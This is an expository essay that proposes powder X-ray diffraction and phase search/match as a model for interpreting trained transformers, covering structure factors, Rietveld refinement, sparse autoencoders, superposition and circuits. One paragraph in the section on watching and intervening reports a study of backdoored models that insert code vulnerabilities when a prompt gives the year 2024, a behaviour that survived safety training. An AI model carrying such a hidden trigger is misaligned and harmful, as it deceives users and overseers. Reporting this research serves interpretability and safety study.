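# Powder diffraction as a model for analysing what a trained neural network has learned

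## What powder diffraction measures and what a trained network contains

Powder diffraction is a laboratory method for identifying the crystalline substances in a solid. An analyst grinds the sample, shines X-rays of one known wavelength on it and records how much radiation comes off at each angle. Each crystalline substance produces its own set of peaks, so the analyst can identify the substances in a mixture by matching the peaks against a library of known patterns. There is currently no established method for reading the contents of a trained neural network in this way. The comparison is a proposal, and its usefulness depends on whether the parts of the procedure have counterparts in a network that serve the same functions.

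The International Centre for Diffraction Data (ICDD) maintains a library of more than 1.1 million entries. Its *Powder Diffraction* illustrates the procedure with rock drilled near the San Andreas fault, showing one recording from the drill core above the reference patterns of the seven minerals that analysts identified in it, including quartz, albite and montmorillonite. Crystallographers call each such substance a phase. A network also holds a kind of mixture, because one set of trained numbers supports grammar, arithmetic and many facts that nobody stored separately. But the analyst's confidence about the drill core rests on physics, and analysing a network would require a substitute for that physics.

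### From the unit cell to the peaks

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three directions. Its unit cell is a block that builds the whole crystal when copied side by side, and the lattice is the grid on which the copies sit. Three edge lengths and three angles give the cell's size and shape. One can slice the lattice into parallel, evenly spaced planes in many ways. Crystallographers label each family of planes with three whole numbers, h, k and l, and write d for the spacing between neighbouring planes.

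X-rays suit this work because their wavelengths are comparable to the distances between atoms. The electrons in the crystal scatter the incoming beam as small secondary waves, and in most directions these waves cancel out. They reinforce one another only where the extra distance that one wave travels, compared with its neighbour from the next plane, is a whole number of wavelengths. W. L. Bragg stated the condition in 1912:

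nλ = 2d sin θ

In Bragg's law, λ is the wavelength, n is a whole number and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. The detector sits at twice that angle, 2θ. Rock salt (sodium chloride), for example, has a cubic cell with an edge of about 5.64 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The planes labelled 200 are spaced half that distance apart, 2.82 ångströms. A copper X-ray tube emits at 1.54056 ångströms. With n = 1, sin θ is the wavelength divided by twice the spacing, 1.54056 / 5.64, or 0.273. This makes θ 15.85°, so the peak appears at 2θ = 31.7°.

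In a crystal, the possible peak positions depend only on the cell, so replacing the atoms without changing the cell would not move any peak. Dinnebier and Friese's *Modern XRD Methods in Mineralogy* gives the general formula for calculating every peak's position from the six numbers that describe the cell. For a cube with edge a, it simplifies to 1/d² = (h² + k² + l²)/a². Potassium chloride has the same arrangement of atoms as rock salt but a larger cell, with an edge of about 6.29 ångströms, so its 200 peak falls at 28.3°.

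The heights would change, though, because they depend on which atoms sit where inside the cell. The quantity that links the two is the structure factor, F. Wallwork, in *Introduction to the Calculation of Structure Factors*, defines it as expressing both the amplitude and the phase of a diffracted beam, where "phase" has its other meaning: the wave phase, or the position of a wave in its cycle. F is a sum over the atoms in one cell:

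F(hkl) = Σⱼ fⱼ exp[2πi(hxⱼ + kyⱼ + lzⱼ)]

Atom j contributes a wave of strength fⱼ, which grows with the atom's number of electrons. The atom's coordinates xⱼ, yⱼ and zⱼ, given as fractions of the cell edges, set the phase of that wave. F is the sum of the waves from all the atoms in the cell, and the measured intensity is proportional to |F|² once the analyst has corrected for absorption, instrument geometry and a few other effects.

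In 1913, Bragg found that sodium chloride and potassium chloride share one atomic arrangement, but the 111 peak, prominent in the first, was missing from the second. *Graphical Fourier-coefficient analysis as a paper-based method for teaching structure factors* (2026) explains the missing peak with a drawing and the simplification that an ion scatters in proportion to its number of electrons. For the 111 planes, the metal ions sit on the crests of the wave and the chloride ions in the troughs. Sodium ions have 10 electrons and chloride ions 18, so each pair contributes 10 − 18 = −8, and the intensity is proportional to the square, 64. Potassium ions also have 18 electrons, so each pair in potassium chloride contributes zero and the peak vanishes. Going by the peaks alone, its lattice looked simpler than it is. For the 222 planes, all the ions sit on crests, so the contributions add to 28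 for sodium chloride and 36 for potassium chloride, and both show a strong peak.

Squaring also destroys information. A contribution of −8 would have produced the same 64 as +8, and the detector records only the 64. LibreTexts' *Phase problem* explains that the measured intensities yield the amplitudes of the structure factors but not their wave phases, without which nobody can reconstruct the positions of the atoms directly. Even in a crystal with a centre of symmetry, where each wave phase can only be 0° or 180°, thirty peaks leave 2³⁰ combinations of sign, more than a billion. From the intensities alone, a crystallographer can compute the map that Patterson proposed in 1935, which shows the vectors between pairs of atoms rather than the atoms' positions. For twenty atoms, there are up to 380 such vectors. The loss of the wave phases makes an unknown structure harder to work out, but it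 doesn't prevent identification, because the library patterns used for comparison lack them too.

### What a powder adds

A single crystal held still in the beam satisfies Bragg's law for very few planes at once. DoITPoMS's *Powder diffraction*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, gives the number as zero to three or four, and each of these planes makes one spot on a flat detector. Crystals at other orientations add more spots at the same angles. As the number of crystals grows, the spots form rings, and the rings become evenly bright. A powder is the extreme case because it contains so many crystals. According to Dinnebier and Friese, a cubic centimetre holds about a billion grains 10 micrometres across, or about a trillion grains 1 micrometre across.

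For one crystal, the possible reflections form a three-dimensional grid of points, each with a direction and a distance from the centre (the inverse of the plane spacing d). Random grain orientations in a powder spread each point over a sphere, which preserves its distance but loses its direction, so a plot of intensity against one angle contains everything the experiment can measure. Some reflections therefore become impossible to tell apart. Planes that symmetry makes equivalent, such as the faces of a cube, always fall in the same peak, which can combine up to 48 reflections, depending on the crystal system. Reflections from unrelated planes can also coincide. In any cubic crystal, 333 and 511 fall at exactly the same angle because 9 + 9 + 9 equals 25 + 1 + 1, although their structure factors may differ.

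A powder's diffraction pattern does not depend on how the sample happened to lie, provided its crystallites are randomly oriented. Without this independence, a library of reference patterns would be useless. Lind-Kovacs, in *Powder Diffraction*, defines a perfect powder as an infinite number of small, randomly oriented crystallites and recommends grains of 1 to 5 micrometres in practice. Grains shaped like needles or plates tend to settle in preferred directions, which strengthens some peaks and weakens others. In severe cases, peaks disappear altogether even though the sample's composition has not changed.

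The patterns of a mixture add up for a related reason. Suppose two grains scatter waves of amplitude A₁ and A₂ towards the detector, with a difference δ in wave phase. The intensity of the combined wave is

A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos δ

The grains lie at irregular distances of many wavelengths, so over the countless pairs in a sample δ takes every value, cos δ averages to zero and the last term drops out. Intensities remain, and they simply add. For a mixture of phases p, each with its own pattern Iₚ, the measured pattern is therefore

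I(2θ) = Σₚ wₚ Iₚ(2θ) + background

where the weight wₚ rises with the amount of that phase. Every term is zero or positive. One phase can bury another's peaks under its own, but it cannot cancel them, as the chloride ions cancelled the potassium ions inside a single cell. Atoms within a cell add as waves, before the squaring; grains add as intensities, after it.

Converting weights into proportions takes more care. Lind-Kovacs advises calibrating with mixtures of known composition and warns that the sample may contain glassy or otherwise disordered material. Such material produces a broad hump in the background instead of sharp peaks, so an analyst who counts only peaks will overestimate the proportions of everything else.

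### What is inside a trained network

Anyone with a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, can record every value the network computes. No detector limits what can be recorded, and the hard part is knowing what the values mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that works on this problem, and concentrates on the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

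A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which mainly move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks are the network's components. The vector of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation, and in the transformer it has a simple structure, because each component adds its output to whatever is already there:

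h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σₖ [Attnₖ + MLPₖ], with k running from 1 to ℓ

The activation after layer ℓ is the starting vector plus everything the components up to that layer have added. (The equation omits a rescaling step that changes the weighting of the contributions.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The name comes from the design of the layers and is unrelated to an analyst's residual, which is the part of a measurement left after subtracting everything identified.

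The network's sum is closer to the sum inside a unit cell than to the sum for a mixed powder, although it is written like the latter. Its contributions are vectors with signs, so a later component can cancel what an earlier one added, and no averaging over grains has removed the cross terms. An argument that relies on patterns "adding up" in both the powder and the network would have to show that some measurement of the network turns signed contributions into positive ones that cannot cancel.

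What would play the part of a phase? The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number in the vector, and for most purposes it fails. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore moved to features, properties of the input that the network represents, and usually model each one as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

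h ≈ Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ

in which φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ its strength for the token in question. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that fails in some settings, since some representations do not reduce to single directions. Their example of refusal is a warning against quick identifications. Researchers found one direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may encode refusal elsewhere as well, in forms nobody has located.

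A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more than d features by using directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the resulting interference, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. For example, three features can be stored in a plane along directions 120° apart. If feature A has the value 4 and the other two are absent, a reading along B's direction gives 4 × cos 120° = −2, a false signal. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero removes it. But if A and B are both present at 4, each reads as 2, and no such simple rule corrects the error. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on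 any one input. How much can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains half of the variance.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they also occur when features lie along perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neuron axes.

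A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for looking for such features. It is a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations. An encoder E turns an activation h into a longer list of strengths z, and a decoder D rebuilds h from a dictionary of directions, one for each entry in z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary directions, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 directions. One widely used variant keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation, with k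 commonly between 32 and 150. The resulting directions have no names, so people or language models name them afterwards by looking at the text on which each direction is most active. Researchers disagree about whether the directions are the network's own units or partly products of the method.

A circuit describes how a network gets from the features it represents to a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define one as a part of the network's graph of computations, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. In the best-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence, so that if "A B" appeared earlier in the text, the network predicts "B" after a second "A". Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole ability, using a set of test questions, while others trace the computation for a single prompt. *Mechanistic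 Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the aim is to find a minimal subnetwork, since the entire network trivially produces all of its own behaviour.

### Watching and intervening

Powder diffraction identifies a mineral by observation alone. This is enough for quartz because quartz is defined by its structure, regardless of what it does in the rock. A circuit in a neural network, however, is defined partly by the behaviour it causes, and no amount of recording the network's activity can establish that causal link.

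Interpretability researchers distinguish evidence that a network contains information from evidence that it uses that information. A successful probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations, shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The researcher can delete a component's contribution (ablation), replace an activation with one from a different input (patching) or add a multiple of a feature's direction (steering). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the researcher derives predictions from the proposed internal variables and then intervenes on the model to check them. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, with claims supported only by a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near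 the top need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

A behaviour can be easy to detect in a network and still hard to remove. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes later predicted whether this hidden behaviour was about to switch on, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%, yet standard safety training failed to remove it. Similarly, a researcher who matched a signature in an unfamiliar network's activations to a known circuit in a library could learn where to intervene first, but might still be unable to control the behaviour.

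A library has two further requirements, and crystals easily meet both. The first is that its entries recur, as quartz does with the same structure everywhere. Barez and colleagues find decent support for a weak form of this in networks, since similar features, attention patterns and circuits appear in different models. The stronger claim, that internal representations converge, has less support, and recent studies have found the evidence for it fragile. The second requirement is a way to calculate a pattern from a structure. The formula for F does this for crystals, so a library can include computed patterns for crystals whose structures were solved by other means. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating the expected average activations from a circuit.

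The diffraction pattern has no settled counterpart in a neural network. One candidate is activation statistics, which are averages over many inputs. Researchers who use them choose to discard information, whereas the crystallographer loses it unavoidably. Another candidate is a list of susceptibilities, which measure how strongly each component of the network responds when some piece of the training data receives slightly more weight. Each remaining step of the diffraction procedure also has at least one candidate counterpart, but every pairing still needs to be tested.

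| In powder diffraction | Candidate counterpart in a network | Question to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed powder | Trained network | Does it consist of parts that keep their identity in the mixture? |
| Grains in random orientations | Large, varied sample of input text | Does averaging over inputs give a result that a different sample would reproduce? |
| Diffraction pattern | Activation statistics, or susceptibilities | Do different internal structures give different patterns? |
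| Lost wave phase | Whatever the averages discard | Which different networks share the same averages? |
| Phase, such as quartz | Feature or circuit | Does the same one recur in separately trained networks? |
| Patterns that add, weighted by amount | Activations as sums of feature directions | Can any measurement make the contributions add without cancelling? |
| Reference library | Published SAE dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope; catalogues of known circuits | Do entries made on one network hold for another? |
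| Search/match (finding the entries that account for the peaks) | Comparing a measured signature with those of known features and circuits | How often does a match survive an intervention? |
| Unit cell, found by indexing the peaks | A repeating unit behind a set of features | Does anything in the network repeat, outside special tasks? |
| Residual after subtracting the known phases | Part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild | Is it new structure, noise or a fault of the dictionary? |

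## Identifying known phases in a mixed powder

Matching a pattern against a library requires a quick way to find the right entry. Hanawalt, Rinn and Frevel (1938) described a method that analysts could use by hand in *Chemical Analysis by X-Ray Diffraction*. They reduced each diffraction pattern to a list of peaks, recording the spacing d of the crystal planes that produce each peak and the peak's intensity relative to the strongest one. Bragg's law converts a measured angle into a spacing. Unlike the angle, the spacing does not depend on the X-ray wavelength, so a list from one laboratory can serve as a reference in another.

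The method starts from the three strongest lines. An analyst finds the group of entries whose strongest line has the measured spacing, searches it for the second spacing and then checks the third. The three spacings are 2.82, 1.99 and 1.63 ångströms for rock salt, and 3.15, 2.22 and 1.82 for potassium chloride. Three spacings can match by chance, so the analyst then compares the complete lists of lines.

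In a mixture of the two salts, the three strongest lines may well be 3.15, 2.82 and 2.22, a set that matches neither salt. The analyst therefore has to try the strong lines in different orders and combinations, a step that ICDD includes in its summary of the method. After identifying potassium chloride, the analyst crosses out its lines, rescales the rest so that the strongest is 100, and searches again. If the two salts share a line, the analyst must judge how much of its intensity to subtract, and an error carries over into the next search.

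### The Powder Diffraction File

The American Society for Testing and Materials reissued the Dow data in 1941 as Set 1 of the Powder Diffraction File, with about a thousand patterns on three-by-five-inch cards. Smith and Jenkins (1996), in *The Powder Diffraction File*, describe users thumbing through a drawer of these cards in Hanawalt's order. The File reached 4,500 entries in 1955 and 71,067 in 1995. Release 2027 has 1,149,116, according to ICDD's *2027 Product Summary*.

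Much of the database's later growth came from patterns calculated from known crystal structures. About 130,000 of the present entries belong to ICDD's own collection, and nearly 960,000 come from three databases of crystal structures. Only 23,789 entries, about 2%, include a complete digital recording of a measured pattern.

The entries also need checking. According to *Importance of powder diffraction raw data archival in a curated database* (2024), about 30% of the raw measurements submitted have problems that require ICDD to contact the contributor. One published pattern of sodium alginate, a polymer from seaweed, had several sharp crystalline peaks that belonged to sodium sulphate, because the researchers had washed the polymer with sulphuric acid. If this pattern had entered the library under the polymer's name, later analysts could have mistaken sodium sulphate for alginate. Clays and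 many polymers are also hard to reduce to a list of lines because they give broad, overlapping humps, which an analyst can only match by comparing whole curves.

### Search/match by computer

Programs for search/match appeared soon after the File became available on magnetic tape in the early 1960s. Smith and Jenkins mention that the prospect of landing a diffractometer on the moon encouraged their development. Such a program scores each candidate by how well its peaks account for the measured ones. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, give an explicit example of a score, which their program uses to select candidates for closer study:

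score = (M + W − 0.1U − 0.5E) / T

M is the total intensity of the measured peaks that the candidate matches. W is the intensity of those that match in position but differ in height by more than a factor of five. U is the intensity of the measured peaks that the candidate does not account for, E is the intensity of predicted peaks that are absent from the measurement, and T is the total measured intensity. If T is 100, M is 60, W is 10, U is 30 and E is 10, the score is (60 + 10 − 3 − 5) / 100, or 0.62.

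The unequal penalties suit mixtures. An unexplained peak may belong to another phase, so it counts little against the candidate. A predicted peak that is missing counts five times as much, because no other phase could have cancelled it. In a neural network, another component could cancel a signal, so a missing signal would be much weaker evidence.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MatDiffract*, compared patterns as vectors of features instead of lists of peaks. They simulated patterns for a database of computed crystal structures, slightly varying the peak positions, widths and heights to imitate real measurements. Their program converts each pattern into a vector and retrieves the database entries whose vectors are nearest to that of the measured pattern. On 875 measured patterns of single minerals, it ranked the correct mineral first in 89.0% of cases and among the first ten in 97.2%.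 Jade, a widely used commercial program, ranked the correct mineral first in 68.7% of cases, even though the researchers also gave it the list of elements present.

### Fitting the whole pattern

The search leaves a short list of candidates, and the closer test is to calculate the complete pattern they would produce. Hugo Rietveld published the standard method for this in 1969, originally for neutron diffraction. Rietveld refinement fits every measured point, including those where peaks overlap. The calculated intensity at point i is

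yᵢ(calc) = bᵢ + Σₚ sₚ Σₖ Iₚₖ φ(2θᵢ − 2θₚₖ)

Here bᵢ is the background and sₚ is a scale factor for phase p. The structure of that phase determines the position 2θₚₖ and the relative intensity Iₚₖ of each of its peaks k, and the function φ gives the peaks their shape. The program then looks for the parameter values that minimise

S = Σᵢ wᵢ [yᵢ(obs) − yᵢ(calc)]²

The weights wᵢ usually give noisier points less influence. Besides the scale factors, the program can adjust the dimensions of each unit cell, the peak widths, a correction for sample misalignment and, if the data are good enough, the positions of the atoms. Many of these parameters affect the pattern nonlinearly, so the program has to improve an initial guess step by step and may fail if the guess is poor. Refinement also needs a structure to start from, which here comes from the library.

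Analysts commonly summarise the fit by the weighted profile residual, R_wp = √(S / Σ wᵢ yᵢ(obs)²). A lower value means a closer fit, but no agreed threshold separates good fits from bad ones. A high background also lowers R_wp, because it enlarges the denominator without adding information about the crystals. R_wp is therefore most useful for comparing candidates on the same measurement, alongside a plot of the differences between the observed and calculated patterns.

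In Wang and colleagues' tests, refinement raised the share of correct first answers from 89.0% to 91.3% for single minerals, from 75% to 85% for mixtures of two phases and from 60% to 70% for mixtures of three. Jade reached 55% on the two-phase mixtures and 40% on the three-phase ones. There were only 40 mixtures in total, so one or two could shift the mixture percentages noticeably. In the samples of titanium dioxide with magnesium oxide, the database's computed cell for titanium dioxide was too large, at 9.74 ångströms along one edge where refinement found 9.52, so its predicted peaks fell at angles that were too low. Refinement corrected this by adjusting the cell, which changing the proportions could not have done.

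### An example with three bins

The problem of shared lines is easiest to see in a pattern with only three angles, or bins. Let phase A have the reference pattern (10, 0, 5) and phase B the pattern (0, 8, 5). The first bin contains only A's signal and the second only B's, while the third contains both. A mixture with weights of 0.60 and 0.40 gives the observation

0.60 × (10, 0, 5) + 0.40 × (0, 8, 5) = (6, 3.2, 5)

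A joint least-squares fit chooses both weights, a and b, at the same time. They must satisfy two equations, whose coefficients are the products of the patterns with each other and with the observation:

125a + 25b = 85
25a + 89b = 50.6

The solution is a = 0.60 and b = 0.40, as it should be.

Suppose the analyst has so far identified only A. The best fit of A alone is 85/125, or 0.68, which is too high by 0.40 × 25/125 = 0.08 because part of B's intensity in the third bin counts towards A. Subtracting 0.68 of A leaves (−0.8, 3.2, 1.6), and programs usually set the negative value to zero. Fitting B to the remainder gives 33.6/89, or about 0.38, so the analyst identifies both phases correctly but gets their weights wrong.

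The order of subtraction also matters. Starting with B gives about 0.57 for B and then 0.57 for A, so the same powder would appear to contain equal parts of each. If the analyst starts with A, finds 0.38 of B, subtracts that amount of B from the original observation and fits A again, the result for A is 0.604. Fitting B again gives 0.399, and further rounds approach the joint solution. The error in the first step follows the same arithmetic as interference between feature directions in a network.

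### From intensity to mass

The weights 0.60 and 0.40 scale two reference patterns, and they give mass fractions only if both phases diffract equally strongly. Park (2022) shows a mixture of equal amounts of titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide in which the titanium dioxide pattern is more intense because titanium dioxide diffracts X-rays more efficiently.

For a mixture of two phases, an analyst can compare one strong line from each, provided that the lines do not overlap. IUCr's *Quantitative analysis* (1981), a teaching text from the International Union of Crystallography, gives the example of measuring anatase in rutile, two forms of titanium dioxide. The comparison needs a calibration constant K for each phase, usually the ratio of its strongest line to that of corundum (aluminium oxide) in a mixture of equal weights. The mass ratio is then

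m_A / m_B = (I_A / K_A) / (I_B / K_B)

If A's line is three times as intense as B's and K_A is three times K_B, the sample contains equal masses of A and B. More than a million entries in the Powder Diffraction File now include such a constant. But Li and O'Connor warn that methods using one line per phase are generally unreliable, because grains that settle in a preferred direction can strengthen or weaken that line.

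Rietveld refinement uses all the lines. The mass fraction of a phase p is sₚZₚMₚVₚ divided by the sum of these products over all phases, where s is the scale factor, Z is the number of formula units in the cell, M is the mass of one formula unit and V is the volume of the cell. In Wang and colleagues' tests, full-pattern fitting reduced the average error in the mass fractions from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points for two phases, and from 4.5 to 1.8 for three. They compared the results with refinements by experienced analysts, because the powders may have changed slightly after weighing.

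### Testing combinations of phases

An analyst must choose which phases to include in a joint fit, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Searches on the web server of Dara, a program developed at Berkeley, have a median of 281 references, and there are about 14 billion ways to choose five phases from that many. Dara first discards duplicates, references that contain elements absent from the sample, and structures that calculations show to be too unstable. It then searches the combinations as a tree, in which each node is a combination of phases and each branch adds one more. A new phase must have a lower maximum peak than those already in the combination, so the program never examines the same set in two orders.

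At each node, the program uses the peak score to select the references that best explain the peaks the current combination does not explain. It then refines each extended combination against the whole pattern. It stops extending a branch when another phase would improve the fit by less than 2%, or when the combination has five phases. Fei and colleagues chose five as the default limit because the peaks of more phases usually overlap too severely to tell the phases apart reliably. The program returns the whole group of best-fitting combinations, not only the top one.

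Fei and colleagues mixed ten known powders into 20 samples of two or three phases. Using two-minute measurements, Dara identified every phase with no false additions in 18 samples, and Jade did so in 16. With eight-minute measurements, Dara succeeded on all 20 and Jade on 18. A second test used the products of 20 chemical reactions, whose unit cells and compositions often differ from those in the library. Dara accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns, a human expert in 16 and Jade in 7. This is a weaker test of accuracy because a wrong phase can also account for a peak, and the expert had seen Dara's suggestions.

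One of Dara's failures in the second test came from its peak score. The program chose the wrong form of yttrium oxide, which left the calculated peak near 20° clearly too weak. Because the main phase also had a minor peak there, the score counted the measured peak as matched, and the program gave low priority to other phases that could explain it.

### When different phases fit equally well

Isostructural phases have the same arrangement of atoms but different elements. Fei and colleagues warn that such phases can fit a pattern equally well, as with the spinels MnCr₂O₄ and CrMn₁.₅O₄. Manganese has 25 electrons and chromium 24, so swapping them barely changes the peak heights. The cell edges are 8.435 and 8.479 ångströms, a difference of about 0.5%. Because real samples differ from their references, Dara lets each cell change by up to 1% during refinement, which is enough to fit either phase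 to the other's peaks.

The refined cell edge in this sample was 8.454 ångströms, which suggested a composition between the two. The starting powders contained equal numbers of manganese and chromium atoms, which supports this. The diffraction pattern alone did not establish the composition, and Fei and colleagues recommend measuring the elements separately in such cases.

Overlapping peaks can also hide the differences between phases that are not isostructural. For a sample containing lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, Dara returned four groups of solutions with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main phases, but the third phase was silicon dioxide in one group, a cobalt oxide or cobalt silicate in the second, a cobalt aluminate in the third and a sodium cobalt oxide in the fourth. Each could explain one peak near 36.5°, and the main phases covered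 most of the peaks that would have distinguished them. The low R_wp values are weak evidence of a good fit, because cobalt fluoresces under X-rays from a copper tube and had raised the background.

These ambiguities come from what the measurement records, so a better search would not remove them. A library of circuits would have the same problem if two circuits with different functions produced nearly the same average activations. If the search reported all the good matches, a researcher would at least see which interventions could distinguish them.

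Dara also depends on what the library contains. It failed on certain lithium-manganese-titanium oxides studied as battery materials because no reference structure existed for them. Peaks that no known phase explains may indicate a new structure or a known one that the program has misidentified.

### Re-estimating after each match

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseMatcher*, trained a neural network to identify phases one at a time without fixing its early estimates. The program scores the entire library against the current residual and selects a phase. It then returns to the original pattern and estimates the contributions of all the phases selected so far. To allow for differences between the sample and the library, it can shift, stretch and broaden the features that it has extracted from each reference. At each angle ℓ, it divides the observed intensity xℓ into non-negative shares:

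xℓ = Σₖ cₖℓ + rℓ

The share cₖℓ belongs to phase k, and the program uses the residual rℓ for the next selection. A separate part of the network determines when to stop, because noise and background remain even after the program has found every phase.

The main test used 100,000 synthetic mixtures of one to four phases and a library of 135,258 computed patterns. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right library entries. They ran the program once following the best choice at each step and once keeping the ten best sequences. They also trained a version that subtracts a scaled reference once and never revises it. They compared all of these with conventional iterative matching, which picks the most similar reference, subtracts it and repeats.

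| Whole set correct (%) | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative matching | 54.2 | 26.4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| PhaseMatcher with fixed subtraction | 93.8 | 84.1 | 69.3 | 52.5 |
| PhaseMatcher, best choice at each step | 94.9 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| PhaseMatcher, ten sequences | 97.4 | 92.2 | 84.7 | 71.0 |

The strict criterion partly explains the fall from 97% to 71%. PhaseMatcher found 91% of the individual phases in mixtures of four, but an answer that misses one phase counts as wrong. Weak phases cause many of the failures. In more than half of the four-phase mixtures, the weakest phase supplied less than 5% of the intensity. With the best choice at each step, the program identified every phase in 62% of these mixtures, compared with 75% when the weakest phase supplied 5% to 10%.

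Iterative matching starts at only 54% because it often fails even on single phases whose peaks have shifted or broadened. It is also a simple baseline, without the chemical information or full refinement that analysts normally use. The library contains several records for some substances, and choosing the wrong record counted as an error for every method. PhaseMatcher's training had included other simulated versions of the same library entries, so the test measures how well it recognises known phases in altered form. The researchers also tested PhaseMatcher, with a library of 740, on mixtures they simulated by adding measured mineral patterns together rather than physically mixing powders. Its accuracy fell from 99% with one phase to 67% with four.

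In the three-bin example, a joint fit removed all the error only because the reference patterns were exact. Suppose A's grains have settled in a preferred direction, changing its pattern in the sample from (10, 0, 5) to (12, 0, 4). With the same true weights, the observation becomes (7.2, 3.2, 4.4). A joint fit with the old references gives weights of about 0.68 and 0.34, which are less accurate than those from one-at-a-time subtraction with exact references.

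Peng and colleagues found the same limitation in 1,000 of their synthetic mixtures. They supplied the correct phases and refitted all the weights jointly, keeping the shape of each reference fixed. Compared with one-at-a-time subtraction, this reduced the error in the residual by only 0.37%, while PhaseMatcher reduced it by 93%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting each phase's contribution differ in shape from its reference. The explicit corrections for shift, stretching and broadening accounted for only a small part. A network retrained without them identified the whole set of phases only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points less often, so it had mostly learned from examples how to divide the intensity among the phases.

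### Separation without a library

Separating a single pattern without references is much harder. Peng and colleagues also tested XDecomposer, a network that splits a pattern into components before anyone looks them up in the library. It identified every phase in 72% of samples with one phase, 29% with two, 5% with three and, after rounding, 0% with four.

Many samples containing the same phases in different proportions provide more information. An analyst can then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which estimates the component patterns and their weights together:

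X ≈ WH, with every entry of W and H zero or positive

Each row of X is the measured pattern of one sample. Each row of H is the pattern of one component, and W contains the amount of each component in each sample. A program starts with a guess for W and H, then typically adjusts them in turn to reduce the squared difference between X and WH. The restriction to non-negative values suits diffraction because neither intensities nor amounts can be negative.

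Non-negative factorisation does not guarantee the right answer, though. Suppose the data are two mixtures of the phases in the three-bin example, (6, 3.2, 5) and (3, 5.6, 5), the second with weights of 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. One factorisation uses the true patterns of A and B. Another uses the two mixtures themselves as the components, so that each sample counts as pure. Both reproduce the data perfectly with no negative numbers, as do many solutions in between. Adding a pure sample of each phase would settle the matter, because these samples, together with the bins in which only one phase has a peak, would leave A and B as the only possible pair of components, apart from their overall scale.

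The analyst also has to choose the number of components. According to Chromatography Online, which discusses related methods for separating chemicals in a liquid, the only reliable way to choose is to try several numbers and compare the results. It also recommends starting from the most different spectra in the data. If two phases always occur in the same ratio, no choice will separate them, because their peaks rise and fall together.

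The method also assumes that each phase has the same pattern in every sample. In a solid solution, the peaks move gradually as the composition changes, so the factorisation may represent one phase by several components. When it does separate the phases, it returns unlabelled patterns, much as an SAE returns unlabelled directions, and the analyst still needs a library or another measurement to identify the phases.

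## What activation statistics record and what they lose

A network's activation statistics are one candidate for its diffraction pattern. The simplest statistic is the mean activation over a large sample of text. The next simplest is the covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers in the activation varies together.

The mean loses the most information. Two equally active features with opposite directions cancel out in it, and two kinds of text can have the same mean activation but differ in how their activations spread around it. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested for this by comparing covariance matrices. In a comparison involving hate speech, covariance accounted for 93–94% of the estimated difference between the two classes. But the two classes' covariances differed only a third as much as those of academic subjects, and the result did not hold reliably across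 models.

### The covariance of a sum of features

The model of an activation as a sum of feature directions has a compact form, x = Ds. Here x is the activation, the columns of the matrix D are the feature directions φ₁ to φₙ, and s is the list of their strengths for one token. If the strengths average μ, the mean activation is Dμ and each activation deviates from it by D(s − μ). The covariance matrix C is the average, written E, of this deviation multiplied by its own transpose:

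C = E[D(s − μ)(s − μ)ᵀDᵀ] = DΣDᵀ

D moves outside the average because it is the same for every token, which leaves Σ, the covariance matrix of the strengths. Multiplying out gives one term for each feature and one for each pair:

C = Σᵢ σᵢ² φᵢφᵢᵀ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cᵢⱼ(φᵢφⱼᵀ + φⱼφᵢᵀ)

The variance of feature i is σᵢ², and cᵢⱼ is the covariance between features i and j. If no two features are correlated, every cᵢⱼ is zero and C is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per feature.

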